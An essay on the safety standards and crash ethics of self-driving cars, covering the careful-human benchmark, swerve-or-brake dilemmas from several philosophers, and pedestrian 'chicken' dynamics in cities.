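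A human standard can waste a machine's faster reactions. Suppose a car is passing the parked vans at 20 mph when a child steps out 12 metres ahead. If the car brakes at 7 metres per second squared, a human driver who takes a second to react hits the child at about 14 mph, while a machine that reacts in 0.2 seconds stops after 7.5 metres. A manufacturer could sell a machine that also takes a second to react, and it would pass the test because it does no worse than the human, even though the faster machine would have avoided the child.

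Goodall (2016), in *Can You Program Ethics Into a Self-Driving Car?*, gives another reason to expect more of a machine. He imagines a lawsuit in 2034, after a drunk man trips and falls in front of a driverless car. No human could have reacted in time, but courts by then judge the car by what a "reasonable robot" would have done. The car could have crossed the centre line and hit an empty vehicle, and the lawyer for the man's family asks the chief software designer why it didn't.

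Courts rarely ask a human driver for a considered reason for what he did in a crash, because he had no time to think and probably panicked. The designers of a self-driving car can consider the same situation years before it happens. The car also records what its sensors detected, which lets investigators reconstruct the crash. Goodall concludes that regulators and lawyers will be able to hold these cars to "superhuman safety standards". But he thinks the public expects only a considered reason for what the car did, not superhuman wisdom.

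Abbott (2018), in *The Reasonable Computer*, would eventually hold people to the machine's standard as well. He would first make manufacturers liable only for negligence if they can show that their machines are safer than a reasonable person. The law usually holds manufacturers strictly liable for injuries their machines cause, so they may have to pay even if they took reasonable care, whereas a human driver pays only if he was careless. Abbott thinks this difference discourages companies from replacing drivers with safer machines.

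Once machines are safer than people and practical to use instead, Abbott would judge human drivers by the machines' standard. People could still drive, but doing their best would no longer protect them from liability if a computer would have avoided the crash. Abbott argues that this follows from how negligence already works. A clumsy driver is held to the ordinary standard even if he cannot meet it, and every human driver would be clumsy compared with these computers. Later, courts would judge computers against other computers.

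In *Gadsby*, the driver was going 15 to 20 mph. At that speed, a machine with a 0.2-second reaction time and good brakes would have stopped well short of the girl. The judge found the driver blameless, but under Abbott's rule she would have lost. Her insurer would have compensated the girl, which may be a better result, but a court could no longer say that the driver had done anything wrong in the usual sense.

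Abbott's rule would also require courts to choose a particular computer as the standard. If they chose the best system on the market, every other company would be negligent whenever its car had a crash that the leader's car would have avoided. A company could even make itself negligent for crashes in its older cars by releasing better software. If courts chose a typical system, they would be back to judging by an average. In any case, his condition that the machine must be practical to use is far from being met for most drivers, who live where no robotaxi operates.

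### Measurement and delay

The British ministers have some basis for objecting that nobody has defined a measurable higher standard. When the government asked what driving better than a careful human would look like, many answers described things a careful human already does, such as anticipating hazards.

This reply is good for judgement but weaker for reactions. Regulators could easily run a reference driver model with a reaction time of 0.2 seconds and fail any car that crashes when the model does not. They would find it much harder to define a better-than-human speed for passing a school, because they have not yet agreed on what a careful human would do.

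The other reply is that people are hurt or killed during the delay. Suppose that a fleet ready today would prevent 60 injuries a year, and that a stricter standard would hold it back for two years, until it could prevent 80. The delay would allow 120 injuries that the fleet could have prevented. The improved fleet would then prevent 20 more a year, so it would take six years after launch to break even. If the company would have improved the software to the same level anyway, the delay would prevent no additional injuries.

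Delay does much less harm when a fleet is just starting. A pilot of 20 cars might drive a million miles a year. If it did as well as Waymo's cars do in America, it would prevent about three injury crashes a year. Launching too early can also do harm. Teoh and colleagues note that two notorious crashes were enough to damage public confidence and end the programmes responsible. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, and in 2023 a Cruise robotaxi dragged a woman whom another vehicle had thrown into its path.

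It is also unclear whether the public would accept a small improvement. Koopman and Widen cite 2018 research by Liu and colleagues, who found that people might tolerate self-driving cars four or five times as safe as human drivers but would broadly accept them only if they were a hundred times as safe. Waymo's cars have five to six times fewer injury crashes per mile than local drivers, which would put them just above the level people might tolerate. A British survey by DG Cities, a research consultancy, found that safety was not a priority for many people, but that a standard above the careful human could still raise support significantly.

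Regulators can avoid most of the delay by approving cars that drive as well as a careful human and raising the standard later. Participants in the Department for Transport's workshops expected something like this, with benchmarks that change over time. But regulators would have to announce the later standard in advance and be willing to withdraw cars that didn't meet it, since a company with thousands of cars already in service has less reason to improve them quickly.

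A higher standard for driving would still leave out some of the harm cars do. Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) argues that crash counts ignore robotaxis that park in cycle lanes or block emergency vehicles. It also cites a report that Waymo's cars spend nearly 15% more time driving empty than Uber and Lyft cars. It favours public transport, whose passengers die at about a tenth of the rate of drivers. This is a good argument for buses and trains, but it does not help an official decide whether a particular car drives well enough.

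### Should the car copy human habits?

A careful human can serve as a model for how the car behaves, as well as a standard for how safe it has to be. People predict one another's driving from long experience. When a gap opens at a junction, the driver behind expects the car in front to go, and may run into it if it doesn't. In most of the first crashes involving automated cars on public roads, around 2015, human drivers ran into the back of slow-moving test cars.

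Waymo's cars seem to have largely overcome this problem. Teoh and colleagues found that they were hit from behind 40% less often than human-driven cars, although the numbers were too small to rule out an equal rate. Waymo's own figures show a 48% fall in rear-end injury crashes. The software can do less about a crash that the driver behind causes, and this fall is the smallest for any type of injury crash that Waymo lists. Rear-end crashes now make up nearly half of its total.

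Some engineers would let the car bend the rules as people do. Goodall reported in 2016 that Google, which then ran the project that became Waymo, allowed its cars to exceed the speed limit to keep up with traffic when going slower would be dangerous. He also writes that Gerdes and Thornton of Stanford University argued against programming traffic laws as absolute limits. A car that never edges over the centre line could be stuck behind a cyclist for miles.

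Some philosophers object that these habits differ in kind. Speeding, however common, is a bad habit to copy because it exposes other people to more risk than the public has agreed to through its laws. When human and machine driving clash, these philosophers would keep whichever is better and change the other. This will often mean changing how people drive, for example by fitting ordinary cars with devices that limit their speed or stop a drunk person from starting the engine.

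A speed limiter restricts a driver's freedom only by stopping him from breaking the law. A stronger objection is that fitting limiters to millions of older cars would take years. Until then, a self-driving car that keeps to 30 mph will share the road with people doing 40, some of whom will overtake it dangerously. *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* (2023) notes that every strategy proposed so far harms some human value, such as safety, democracy or accountability. For instance, if the car speeds to fit in, a private company has decided which laws its fleet will obey.

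The cyclist is an easier case. A careful driver would wait until the road ahead was clear, cross the line briefly and pass with plenty of room, and would be willing to explain this to a police officer. The careful-driver standard can therefore allow some flexibility without allowing everything ordinary drivers do.

### What people expect of any driver

Fraade-Blanar, Favarò and colleagues (2025), in *Being good (at driving)*, try to describe good driving in a way that applies equally to humans and machines. They call it "Drivership", and they define it by what road users expect of one another. They divide these expectations into three kinds:

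- Empirical expectations are beliefs about what drivers will do, based on experience.
- Normative expectations are beliefs about what drivers ought to do.
- Furtherance expectations concern what drivers could do to make the roads better than they are now.

Good driving mainly means meeting people's normative expectations, as far as physics and technology allow. On a street where most people pass the school at 30 mph, a parent may expect the next car to do 30 but believe it ought to do 15. A car that does 30 matches the parent's prediction but fails the normative expectation. If it could also warn the cars behind it that a child was near the road, it might meet a furtherance expectation.

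Fraade-Blanar and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with the case of Henry Bliss, the first person to die in a car crash in the United States. In September 1899, Bliss stepped off a streetcar in New York and was helping his companion down when a car hit him. A parked truck had forced the car close to the streetcar. The driver broke no traffic law, since the city had no traffic code until 1903, and a court acquitted him of manslaughter. Arguably, though, he could have expected passengers to step down there and slowed before entering the gap.

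The scheme separates what people usually do from what others are entitled to expect, which explains why copying the average driver is a mistake. It also covers behaviour that doesn't affect safety, such as not holding up traffic needlessly. But it does not settle what drivers ought to do when people disagree, so somebody still has to decide, for example, how fast a car should go near the school.

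Four of the seven main authors work at Waymo, which has an interest in where the standards are set. Waymo's safety page describes a comparison with unimpaired drivers as a possible "furtherance expectation", a goal beyond the present norm. The British draft principles treat a sober, attentive driver as the minimum. Waymo is discussing crash statistics, and the data for that comparison do not yet exist, but a company that sees matching this driver as a goal will be satisfied sooner than a regulator that requires it as a minimum.

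### What to copy and what to improve

A self-driving car should behave like a careful human wherever other people have to read its behaviour. It should signal when a human would, slow early enough for a pedestrian to see that it is stopping, and take its turn at a junction without a long pause. It should also show courtesy in the ways human drivers do. A driver who leaves a gap for someone turning out of a side road relies on a shared understanding of what the gap means, so a car that leaves gaps at random will confuse people.

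A self-driving car has no reason to copy human limits that nobody else relies on. Nobody crosses the road counting on the driver to take a second to react, so the car can react as fast as its designers can make it. The driver behind does rely on not having to stop suddenly, but a fast reaction can help him too, because it lets the car brake more gently. If a car doing 30 mph has to stop within 40 metres, it must brake at about 3.4 metres per second squared after a one-second reaction, but only about 2.4 after a 0.2-second reaction.

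The same goes for what the car can detect, which is often more than a human driver could see. If its sensors pick up a child's feet beneath a parked van, the fair comparison is with a careful driver who has also seen them and would slow down.

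## If a crash cannot be avoided, should the car swerve to save more people?

A self-driving car can slow down for parked vans, react in a fifth of a second and still be about to hit somebody. It then has to brake. In rare cases it could also steer away, but only towards someone else, and philosophers have argued at length about whether it should swerve if that would save more people.

Most discussions of this question start from the trolley problem. A runaway tram is about to kill five people, and a bystander can switch it to a side track, where it will kill one. Many people think he may. Yet almost nobody thinks a surgeon may kill a healthy patient to save five others with his organs. Judith Jarvis Thomson, the philosopher who named the problem, wanted to know what explains the difference. For self-driving cars, the question is whether a car that swerves into one person to spare five is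 more like the bystander or the surgeon.

### The case for minimising harm

Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller gave a better defence of harm minimisation in 2017 than the claim that five deaths are worse than one. The philosophers Dietmar Hübner and Lucie White set out that defence in *Crash Algorithms for Autonomous Cars* before criticising it.

Suppose buyers can choose between a car that protects its occupants, however much this harms others, and a car that minimises total harm. Each buyer is safer in the protective car, whatever everyone else buys. Eventually nearly everyone buys one, including people who would have bought the other kind if their neighbours had done the same. But everyone is then in more danger from other people's cars than if all cars minimised harm. Gogoll and Müller conclude that the law should impose one setting on every car.

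To choose the setting, they point out that nobody knows what position he will occupy in a future crash. He might be a passenger or a pedestrian, alone or in a group. If *N* people are equally likely to end up in each of *N* positions, and *h*₁ to *h*ₙ are the expected harms in those positions, then each person's expected harm is

(*h*₁ + *h*₂ + … + *h*ₙ) / *N*.

Each person's risk is the total harm divided by the number of people, so the rule with the lowest total also gives each person the lowest risk. If a car will kill either five people by staying on course or a sixth by swerving, someone who does not know which of the six he will be has a 5/6 chance of dying if it stays on course and a 1/6 chance if it swerves. The economist John Harsanyi had used the same reasoning to argue that a society should distribute its resources to maximise average welfare.

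On this view, the person the car hits cannot complain that the rule ignored his interests, because the rule gave him the best chance of survival before anyone knew who would be standing where. The British draft principles tend towards this view, because under them a car should minimise the potential for harm once a risk has arisen.

### How braking and steering share the tyres' grip

Davnall (2019) argues in *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem* that the car should brake in a straight line, whatever we think about saving the greater number of people, because this is always the least risky option given the information the car can have. She considers a well-maintained car that will hit something whether it brakes straight or swerves, with no other moving vehicle involved.

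When a wheel rolls normally, the patch of tyre touching the road does not slide. Its grip comes from static friction, the friction between surfaces that are not moving against each other. Once the tyre slides, only kinetic friction is left, which is usually weaker. Davnall describes the maximum static friction as a budget. Braking and steering both use this budget, so a car that steers hard has less grip left for slowing down. If the two together need more grip than static friction can supply, the car skids.

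She describes the two forces as adding up. They act at right angles, however, so they combine like the short sides of a right-angled triangle, which makes a swerve less costly than simple addition would suggest. If *G* is the greatest acceleration the tyres can supply in any direction, *B* is the braking and *S* is the sideways acceleration, the car keeps its grip as long as

*B*² + *S*² ≤ *G*².

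Suppose a car is travelling at 30 mph when it begins to respond to somebody 10 metres ahead, and *G*, the most acceleration its tyres can provide, is 8 metres per second squared. If it brakes in a straight line, it hits the person at about 10 mph. To miss him, it might have to move 2 metres sideways within those 10 metres. That takes a sideways acceleration of about 4, which leaves about 7 for braking. The car is then still travelling at about 17 mph, so it hits anyone standing in its new path with nearly three times the energy. This assumes that the car uses all of its tyres' grip, so a patch of wet leaves would make it slide.

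Small differences in speed greatly affect a pedestrian's risk of death. Davnall cites Rosén and Sander, who found that the risk at 31 mph is more than twice the risk at 25 mph and more than five times the risk at 19 mph. A skidding car may also spin and hit something sideways, which is worse for the people inside. According to figures she takes from Richards, a driver's risk of dying in a 30 mph impact is 3% if the car hits head-on and 25% if it is hit from the side. People can also get out of the way more easily when a car brakes in a straight line, because they can see where it is going.

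Davnall is herself trying to minimise expected harm, so none of this is an objection to harm minimisation. Even on her account of the physics, braking is not always better. If a swerving car hits at 17 mph and a braking car at 10 mph, and the faster impact is three times as likely to kill, then swerving into one person still causes fewer deaths on average than braking into five. To rule out swerving in such cases, she has to show that the car cannot know enough about the people around it.

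### What the car would need to know

A car may not be able to tell whether swerving would save more people. Its sensors view a crowd from the side, so if they detect three people in the road and two on the pavement, another two may be hidden behind the pair on the pavement. The car also cannot tell how easily each person would be hurt, and braking into several sturdy young adults might do less harm than swerving into one frail old man. Schoolchildren in the road may jump back towards the pavement just as the car turns that way.

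The car could use government databases or street cameras, but it would have no time to search them once a crash was imminent. It would therefore have to collect information about everyone nearby all the time, which Davnall regards as a serious breach of privacy.

She would not let even an empty car swerve onto a verge that looks clear to avoid one pedestrian, because the verge might hide a bump or a ditch. She concedes that advanced enough radar and lidar, which measures distances with laser light, might detect most such hazards. This part of her argument was likely to weaken as sensors and maps improved. Waymo's NIEON model can swerve in simulation, but a simulator has the position of every object, and finding an empty lane is much easier than counting a crowd and predicting where each person will run.

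Better sensors also cannot give the tyres more grip, so Davnall's rule is still a good default on a crowded street. But the "always" in the rule seems too strong where the space beside the car is plainly empty.

She is more cautious about crashes with a second moving vehicle. If a heavy truck is coming straight at the car, braking does little to reduce the impact, even if the car stops. Whether to swerve depends on the width of the road, the height of the kerb, the truck's path and much else. She still thinks hard braking is a reasonable start, because a slower car can turn more sharply and braking gives the truck's driver more room to correct course.

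### When reckless people endanger a careful one

Lawlor (2021), in *The Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, gives a moral reason not to swerve that would apply even if the car could swerve under perfect control. In a case he calls Follow the Leader, seven adults are waiting to cross a road. One woman sees a car coming, correctly judges that she has time to get clear of its lane, and runs. Five others run after her, later and more slowly. The seventh, a man, stays on the pavement. When the car arrives, the woman is in the opposite lane, which has no traffic, and the five are in the car's way. The car cannot stop in time. It can brake and hit the five, swerve right and hit the woman, or swerve left and hit the man on the pavement.

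A car that minimises harm will hit either the woman or the man, with no reason to choose between them. Most people think swerving onto the pavement is much worse, which suggests that they are not only counting deaths. Lawlor thinks that hitting the woman is wrong too. If nobody or only one person had followed her, she would have been safe, because swerving would not have reduced the number of deaths, but she dies because five people followed her. A rule of swerving towards the smaller number lets reckless people endanger careful ones, and it protects reckless people better the more of them there are.

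A pedestrian who steps out and makes a car wait delays its passengers by a few seconds, whereas swerving kills the woman, who has no part in the encounter between the car and the five. This can happen even if the five don't intend it or know how the car works. If they did know, they could step out in a group and rely on the car to endanger somebody else. Lawlor adds that people have more reason to be careful if their safety depends on their own behaviour.

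However, he does not want the car to judge who is to blame. It could hardly distinguish someone who walked into the road from someone the wind blew there. It also could not hit a motorcyclist who was at fault for jumping a red light without hitting her passenger, who is not to blame.

Instead, Lawlor would have the car respect safe spaces, which include pavements, pedestrian crossings, traffic islands and any other place where a person is entitled to be. The car must not drive into an occupied safe space to reduce the number of casualties elsewhere. But it need not do everything it can to keep such places safe. In another of his cases, a stray car is heading for pedestrians on a pavement, and Lawlor thinks a self-driving car should not ram it off course at some risk to its own passenger.

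His rule has the practical advantage that a car can detect where people are much more easily than why they are there. But under it, if the wind blows two people into the road, the car must hit them rather than swerve into one person on the pavement, although none of the three has been careless. It is also debatable whether the woman in Follow the Leader is in a safe space, since she is standing in a traffic lane after running in front of a car. Lawlor admits that this is controversial. A cyclist in a cycle lane would be a clearer example of someone in a safe space.

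### The truck and the surgeon

Lawlor holds to his rule even when the numbers are overwhelmingly against it. He adapts a case from Nyholm and Smids's *The Ethics of Accident-Algorithms for Self-Driving Cars*, in which a heavy truck suddenly appears in the path of a self-driving car with five passengers. If the car stays in its lane, it has a 90% chance of a collision, which would give each passenger a 40% chance of dying. If it swerves towards the pavement, it has a 10% chance of hitting a pedestrian, who would then have a 10% chance of dying. The expected numbers of deaths are

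- staying in the lane: 0.9 × 0.4 × 5 = 1.8
- swerving: 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01.

Staying in the lane is 180 times as deadly as swerving, but Lawlor still thinks the car should stay. He would allow a swerve that imposed only a negligible risk on the pedestrian, but he considers a 1% chance of death far from negligible. He does not say how low the risk would have to be.

He supports this with a variation on the surgeon case. Suppose the surgeon could save five patients by subjecting a healthy young man, without his consent, to a procedure that had a 1% chance of killing him. Doing so would still be wrong. If a 1% risk is too much to impose in the hospital, Lawlor argues, anyone who would impose it on the road has to explain why the road is different.

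The surgeon needs the young man's body to save the others, and operating on him without consent would be wrong even if the procedure were perfectly safe, so the example shows little about how much a 1% risk matters. The car does not need the pedestrian to save anyone, and the swerve would work better if the pavement were empty. The surgeon also has time to ask the young man's permission, which the car does not.

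Follow the Leader does not support Lawlor's argument here either. It is persuasive because it is unfair to make a careful person suffer for other people's recklessness, but the five passengers have done nothing reckless and are in danger because of the truck.

Lawlor also points out that the percentages are only the car's estimates. But they would have to be very wrong to change the result. Suppose only one in ten of the trucks that the car flags as a threat would actually hit it. Staying in the lane would then cause an average of 0.18 deaths per flagged truck, still 18 times as many as swerving. Davnall's doubts about control are more serious, because a car that mounts a kerb at speed may not stop where its software predicts. If the figures already allow for that, the car should probably swerve.

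The pedestrian's claim to be safe on the pavement can count for a great deal without outweighing a danger 180 times as large. If the difference in danger were much smaller, the swerve might not be justified. Lawlor is right that some limit is needed, but the surgeon example does not show that it should be as strict as Lawlor makes it.

### Rights, claims and people who are not involved

Hübner and White would have the car minimise harm among people already involved in the crash, but would not let it involve anyone else.

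They compare Gogoll and Müller's argument with John Harris's survival lottery. In this thought experiment, a computer picks healthy people at random, and doctors kill them for their organs, saving at least two patients for each person killed. The lottery gives everyone a better chance of a long life, so people who do not know whether they will be patients or donors should vote for it. Since the lottery seems monstrous, the argument must be leaving something out.

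A rule of saving the most people may leave out rights. A person's right not to be harmed usually outranks another person's right to be helped, even when more people need the help. On this view, anyone who would be unhurt if the car did nothing is uninvolved, and the car may not swerve into her. Alternatively, the strength of people's claims to protection may depend on what they have done and what they have reason to expect. Someone sitting in a roadside café is then uninvolved because she has not entered traffic, reasonably expects to be safe and may gain nothing from self-driving cars.

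The choice between rights and claims matters in Follow the Leader. The car will miss the woman if it stays in its lane, so a rule based on rights protects her. A rule based on claims may not, because she knowingly walked into traffic. Hübner and White leave the choice open, but somebody would have to make it before engineers could program the car.

The argument from rights has a further difficulty. In the original tram case, Philippa Foot made the driver, not a bystander, the one who chooses. She thought that a driver who runs down five people has killed them, not merely failed to help them. He owes the five and the one the same duty not to kill, so he should steer towards the one. If a self-driving car is like a driver, the five people ahead also have a right not to be harmed, and the number of people on each side matters again. Hübner and White answer that whoever designs the software is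 more like the bystander.

In *The New Trolley Problem*, Woollard doubts that existing ideas about doing and allowing harm can simply be applied to these cars. Suppose a car is taking a dying passenger to hospital down a narrow road, and a pedestrian is stuck in front of it. The passenger will die if the car stops, and the pedestrian will die if it drives on. Woollard's summary of the article, *What, if any, harm can a self-driving car do?*, concludes that the car should stop. The best explanation is that driving on would do harm to the pedestrian, while stopping would only allow the passenger to die.

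So a car can do harm just by continuing along its path. Woollard makes a similar point about a human driver whose car skids towards a pedestrian and who is too frightened to steer. We would still say that he did the harm, because we treat the car as an extension of his body. We have no such settled practice for driverless cars, and Woollard thinks people may have to agree on one. But if hitting the five in Follow the Leader counts as doing harm, staying in the lane is not mere inaction. The best reasons for staying in it are that the five are where they should not be and the woman had got clear of the danger.

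Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017), a panel of lawyers, philosophers, engineers and others appointed by the transport minister, tried to combine several of these ideas in one rule. The rule prohibits the car from choosing between people by age, sex or health, and from offsetting victims against one another. The commission also said that general programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable", and that people involved in creating a traffic risk must not sacrifice people who are not.

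The ban on offsetting and the permission to reduce injuries seem to conflict. The commission answers that the software is written before anyone knows who will be hurt. It compares this with compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people nobody can identify in advance but lowers the risk for everyone. In TUM's *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving*, commission member Christoph Lütge contrasts this with shooting down a hijacked plane, where the people on board are already identifiable. Germany's constitutional court had forbidden such shootdowns. The commission could not agree on what a car should do when several people are already in immediate danger, and recommended more research.

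The comparison with vaccination works only if the programming reduces the risk to every road user equally, as the commission itself says. Suppose that letting cars swerve onto pavements saved 50 people a year in vehicles and on the road but killed 10 people on pavements, so that deaths fell by 40. Someone who walks everywhere and crosses only at the lights would gain almost nothing, and she would be more likely to be killed on the pavement. Gogoll and Müller's assumption that everyone is equally likely to be in every position doesn't hold for her either. Harm minimisation may be in most people's interest, but that doesn't show that everyone would choose it for themselves.

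### May the car sacrifice its passengers?

A car with one passenger is on a mountain road when five pedestrians run in front of it. It can brake but still hit them, swerve into a sixth person on the pavement, or drive off a cliff. Lawlor thinks it should brake, because the passenger is in a legally driven car and has done nothing wrong, so the car is a safe space for her, just as the pavement is for the sixth pedestrian. Otherwise, any group that ran into the road could cause the car to drive her off the cliff.

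The German commission also refuses to require passengers to give up their lives for others. Lütge considers a child in front of a car on a cliff road and concludes, like Lawlor, that the car should brake as hard as it can, because programmers cannot decide to sacrifice the person inside. But the commission also says that people involved in creating a risk must not sacrifice those who are not, and someone travelling by car seems to be involved in creating the risk.

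Kauppinen, in *Who Should Bear the Risk When Self-Driving Vehicles Crash?*, takes this further and argues that unavoidable harm should fall, where possible, on whoever is responsible for the danger. He counts people as responsible, even when they are not to blame, if they acted voluntarily, could have foreseen a real risk, and could have done something else without an unreasonable burden.

Suppose three students racing home from a party jump over a wall in front of a truck, and the driver can avoid them only by swerving into a man on the footpath. Kauppinen thinks the driver should not swerve, because the students created the danger. But suppose the three are marathon runners who followed a misleading sign onto a road open to traffic. They are no more responsible for the danger than the man on the footpath, so Kauppinen thinks the driver should swerve and hit one person instead of three.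 Under Lawlor's rule, the driver should not swerve into the man in either case.

A car cannot reliably tell a lost runner from a reckless one. Kauppinen accepts this and sees it as a reason to limit self-driving cars where they meet many people, or to have humans take over there. But a robotaxi may have no human on board able to take over.

Kauppinen thinks, however, that the car can consider its own passenger's responsibility for the risk. Anyone who travels by car when he could easily have stayed at home exposes other people to a small, foreseeable risk. Suppose a well-maintained car goes out of control through freak circumstances and heads for a woman sunbathing in a park. It can either hit her or plunge into a ravine with its passenger. A human driver might be allowed to save himself, but a programmer has no special duty to the passenger. Kauppinen would therefore have the car direct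 more of the risk to the passenger by default. Since the passenger is only slightly more responsible than the sunbather, he suggests that the car could choose at random, with perhaps a 4/5 chance of risking the passenger's life and a 1/5 chance of risking the sunbather's.

Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin object that the passenger has done only what other passengers do, and has been unlucky. Kauppinen replies that this shows the passenger is not to blame, but not that the sunbather should suffer for the passenger's choice to travel. This reply is fair when the passenger is an adult who owns the car. It is less convincing for a robotaxi, where the company maintains the car and profits from the trip but cannot be hurt in the crash. The passenger may also be a child, or someone who cannot drive and has no other way to reach a doctor. By Kauppinen's test, such people bear little or no responsibility,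 and the car will often be unable to identify them.

His principle is clearer in the case of the adult who steps out from behind the parked vans because he is sure the car will brake. The adult is far more responsible for the danger than the passengers are, so the car should not endanger them to spare him. A small child who runs out is not responsible at all. If the car could tell the two apart, it would have more reason to put its passengers at risk for the child.

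Most of these difficulties disappear if the car is empty, as robotaxis often are. The German commission would have a car accept damage to property to prevent injury to people. With no other traffic around, an empty car should therefore drive into a wall rather than a pedestrian, if it can do so under control. A parked van is a worse target because somebody may be in it or behind it.

Woollard also asks whether the law could require empty cars to rescue people. We do not usually require human drivers to put their own bodies in the way of a runaway vehicle, partly because their bodies belong to them. That reason does not apply to an empty car. Woollard thinks regulators could make reducing deaths where possible a condition of letting empty cars on the road, if people agreed the manoeuvre was permissible and the law protected the companies involved. The stray car heading for the pavement would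 still be a hard case, because ramming it could kill the people inside.

Woollard finds it too demanding to use the car as a barrier when it has passengers, but for a slightly different reason from the one that excuses a human driver. The passengers would not be asked to do anything, but the car would expose them to danger, so they need protection against being harmed rather than permission not to help.

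### How people divide a small risk

Cars distribute risk between people long before a crash is certain. A car that passes between a cyclist and a van makes the cyclist safer by moving towards the van. Krügel and Uhl (2022), in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, criticise the advice to just hit the brakes because it does not cover such choices. They asked people in Germany where a self-driving car should drive between two other road users.

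Each participant saw one of 29 traffic scenes and could move the car sideways in 99 steps. The chance of a crash was very small and lowest in the middle of the lane. Moving closer to one vehicle made a collision with it more likely, and any collision would kill everyone in both vehicles. In some scenes the self-driving car was empty, and in others participants had to imagine themselves inside it.

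On average, participants placed the car closer to the vehicle with fewer people in it. They did this to about the same extent when they were passengers, although leaving the middle of the lane increased their own risk of dying. The shift was modest. The researchers estimated that participants moved the car roughly eight or nine of the 99 steps when the numbers changed from equal to five people against one. Participants also gave cyclists slightly more room than a car with one occupant, even though a crash would have been equally deadly for both.

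In 2016 Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan had found people less altruistic, since most would not want to buy a car that might sacrifice them. Krügel and Uhl suggest that people are more altruistic when they face a small risk than when they face certain death, just as someone may enter a burning building to save a child if he thinks he will probably survive. This fits Kauppinen's point that asking passengers to accept a tiny chance of dying for a stranger is much less demanding than asking them to give up their lives.

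The survey is weaker evidence about what people would accept in a real car, because participants risked nothing by moving a picture on a screen. More than half of the 4,104 people who started were excluded for failing at least one of two comprehension questions, so the remaining 1,807 may not represent the country well. In a follow-up, though, 50 of 57 people correctly identified the middle of the lane as the safest position for themselves, so most of them probably understood what they were giving up.

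The other road users in the 29 scenes were all driving or cycling normally, and the participants accepted a little more danger for their sake. They might have been less willing to do so for someone who had stepped into the road because he knew the car would make room for him.

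## Why would a car that always gives way invite people to exploit it?

A pedestrian and a car that reach the same piece of road at the same time are playing the game of chicken. *Autonomous cars, pedestrians, and the game of chicken* (2019), a post on an economics blog, gives the payoffs below, with the car's first in each pair.

| | Pedestrian goes | Pedestrian stays |
|---|---|---|
| Car goes | −3, −5 | 3, 1 |
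| Car stays | 1, 3 | 0, 0 |

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of choices in which neither side could do better by changing only its own choice. In two of this game's equilibria, one side goes and the other stays. In another, each side chooses at random. The car then goes a third of the time and the pedestrian three-sevenths of the time, so they collide in one encounter out of seven.

Rules and customs mostly prevent this. Traffic lights show whose turn it is, and children learn to look both ways and let cars pass when there is no crossing. Customs differ between cities. Scientific American's *How Pedestrians Will Defeat Autonomous Vehicles* describes Romans strolling across streets where tourists hesitate and then dash, because the Romans know how local drivers behave.

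If the car always gives way, nobody needs a custom to decide who goes. A pedestrian who knows that the car will stay gets 3 for going and 0 for staying, so he goes every time. A player usually wins at chicken by convincing the other side that he won't back down, which a company can't do when everyone knows its cars always brake.

The blog post was a reply to two Australian researchers, Jason Thompson and Gemma Read, who had made the argument in The Conversation with different payoffs. In their version, a human driver does better by going even if the pedestrian goes too, and a pedestrian facing a self-driving car does better by going even if the car does. According to the post, this is a mistake, because both cases end in a collision that hardly anyone would want. Thompson and Read's conclusion still holds with the corrected payoffs, but only if the pedestrian knows that the car will stop.

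A sober, attentive human driver also stops for a pedestrian who has stepped out, because the driver's payoff is 1 for stopping and −3 for carrying on. People still wait because not every driver is like that. UC Santa Cruz's *Pedestrians may run rampant in a world of self-driving cars* mentions drivers who are distracted, drunk or sociopathic. The danger that keeps people on the pavement therefore comes largely from human failings, which self-driving cars are supposed to remove.

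### How small a risk deters people

Let *b* be what a pedestrian gains by crossing first, *C* what a collision would cost him, and *p* the probability that the car fails to stop. If he steps out, he can expect to gain (1 − *p*)*b* − *pC*. This is better than waiting whenever

*p* < *b* / (*b* + *C*).

If saving a few seconds is worth 1 and a collision is worth −1,000, the threshold is 1/1,001, so a risk of about one in a thousand is enough to deter him. Someone late for a train might value the time at 10 and would accept a risk of about one in a hundred.

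Suppose a pedestrian gains 1 by stepping out in front of a car that stops and loses 1,000 if it hits him. If one human driver in 200 would fail to stop, he loses about 4 on average by stepping out, so he waits. If a self-driving car would fail to stop only once in 100,000 times, he gains about 0.99 on average, so he steps out. If he knew the car would always stop, he wouldn't be deterred at all, however severe a collision would be. But the car doesn't have to be perfect, because any failure rate well below one in a thousand has much the same effect.

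Good brakes and quick reactions also lower *C*, since the car will be going more slowly if it does hit him. If *C* fell from 1,000 to 100, he would accept a risk of almost one in a hundred.

A machine that yields to everyone may never get anywhere, which roboticists call the freezing robot problem. In *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, Soni and Fox (2026) study a possible solution called Sequential Chicken, a model in which a car and a pedestrian approach the same point and repeatedly choose to go slow or fast. Each becomes more likely to yield as they get closer, but never certain to. The small remaining risk of a collision gives both a reason to yield. Whether a company may deliberately keep such a risk is a separate moral question.

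### What could happen to cities

Millard-Ball (2016), in *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles*, applies the game of chicken to whole cities. He assumes that self-driving cars avoid risk, obey the law and are never drunk or distracted, and that pedestrians know this. He also assumes that the cars see far enough ahead and drive slowly enough to stop. Pedestrians now usually let cars pass even where they themselves have the right of way, but under these assumptions they could cross whenever they liked.

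He describes three possible outcomes. In the first, which he calls pedestrian supremacy, people take over the streets of dense city centres. Cars drop their passengers at the edge, and more people walk or cycle. In the second, governments protect traffic speeds with fences, fewer crossings and stricter enforcement of jaywalking laws. The law might also put most of the liability for a collision on a pedestrian who crossed illegally.

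In the third scenario, people keep driving themselves because self-driving cars are too slow. Human drivers still pose what Millard-Ball, quoted in the Maclean's article *The war between autonomous cars and pedestrians*, calls a "credible threat" of hitting jaywalkers. They would get through town faster because they are more dangerous, so self-driving cars could lose customers despite being safer.

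By a simple calculation, a car doing 20 mph loses about 8 seconds if it brakes gently, waits four seconds for someone to cross and pulls away again. Its average speed falls to about 12 mph if this happens every 100 metres, and to about 8 mph if it happens every 50 metres. Millard-Ball told The Register (*Self-driving cars doomed to be bullied by pedestrians*, 2016) that the cars would still be viable in cities, only slower, and that some pedestrians would let them through.

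Thompson and Read are more pessimistic. They imagine thousands of people in a dense city centre learning that traffic is harmless. Pedestrians would then walk almost wherever they liked, and the cars would be gridlocked. They suggest that always giving way could make the cars unworkable as mass transport.

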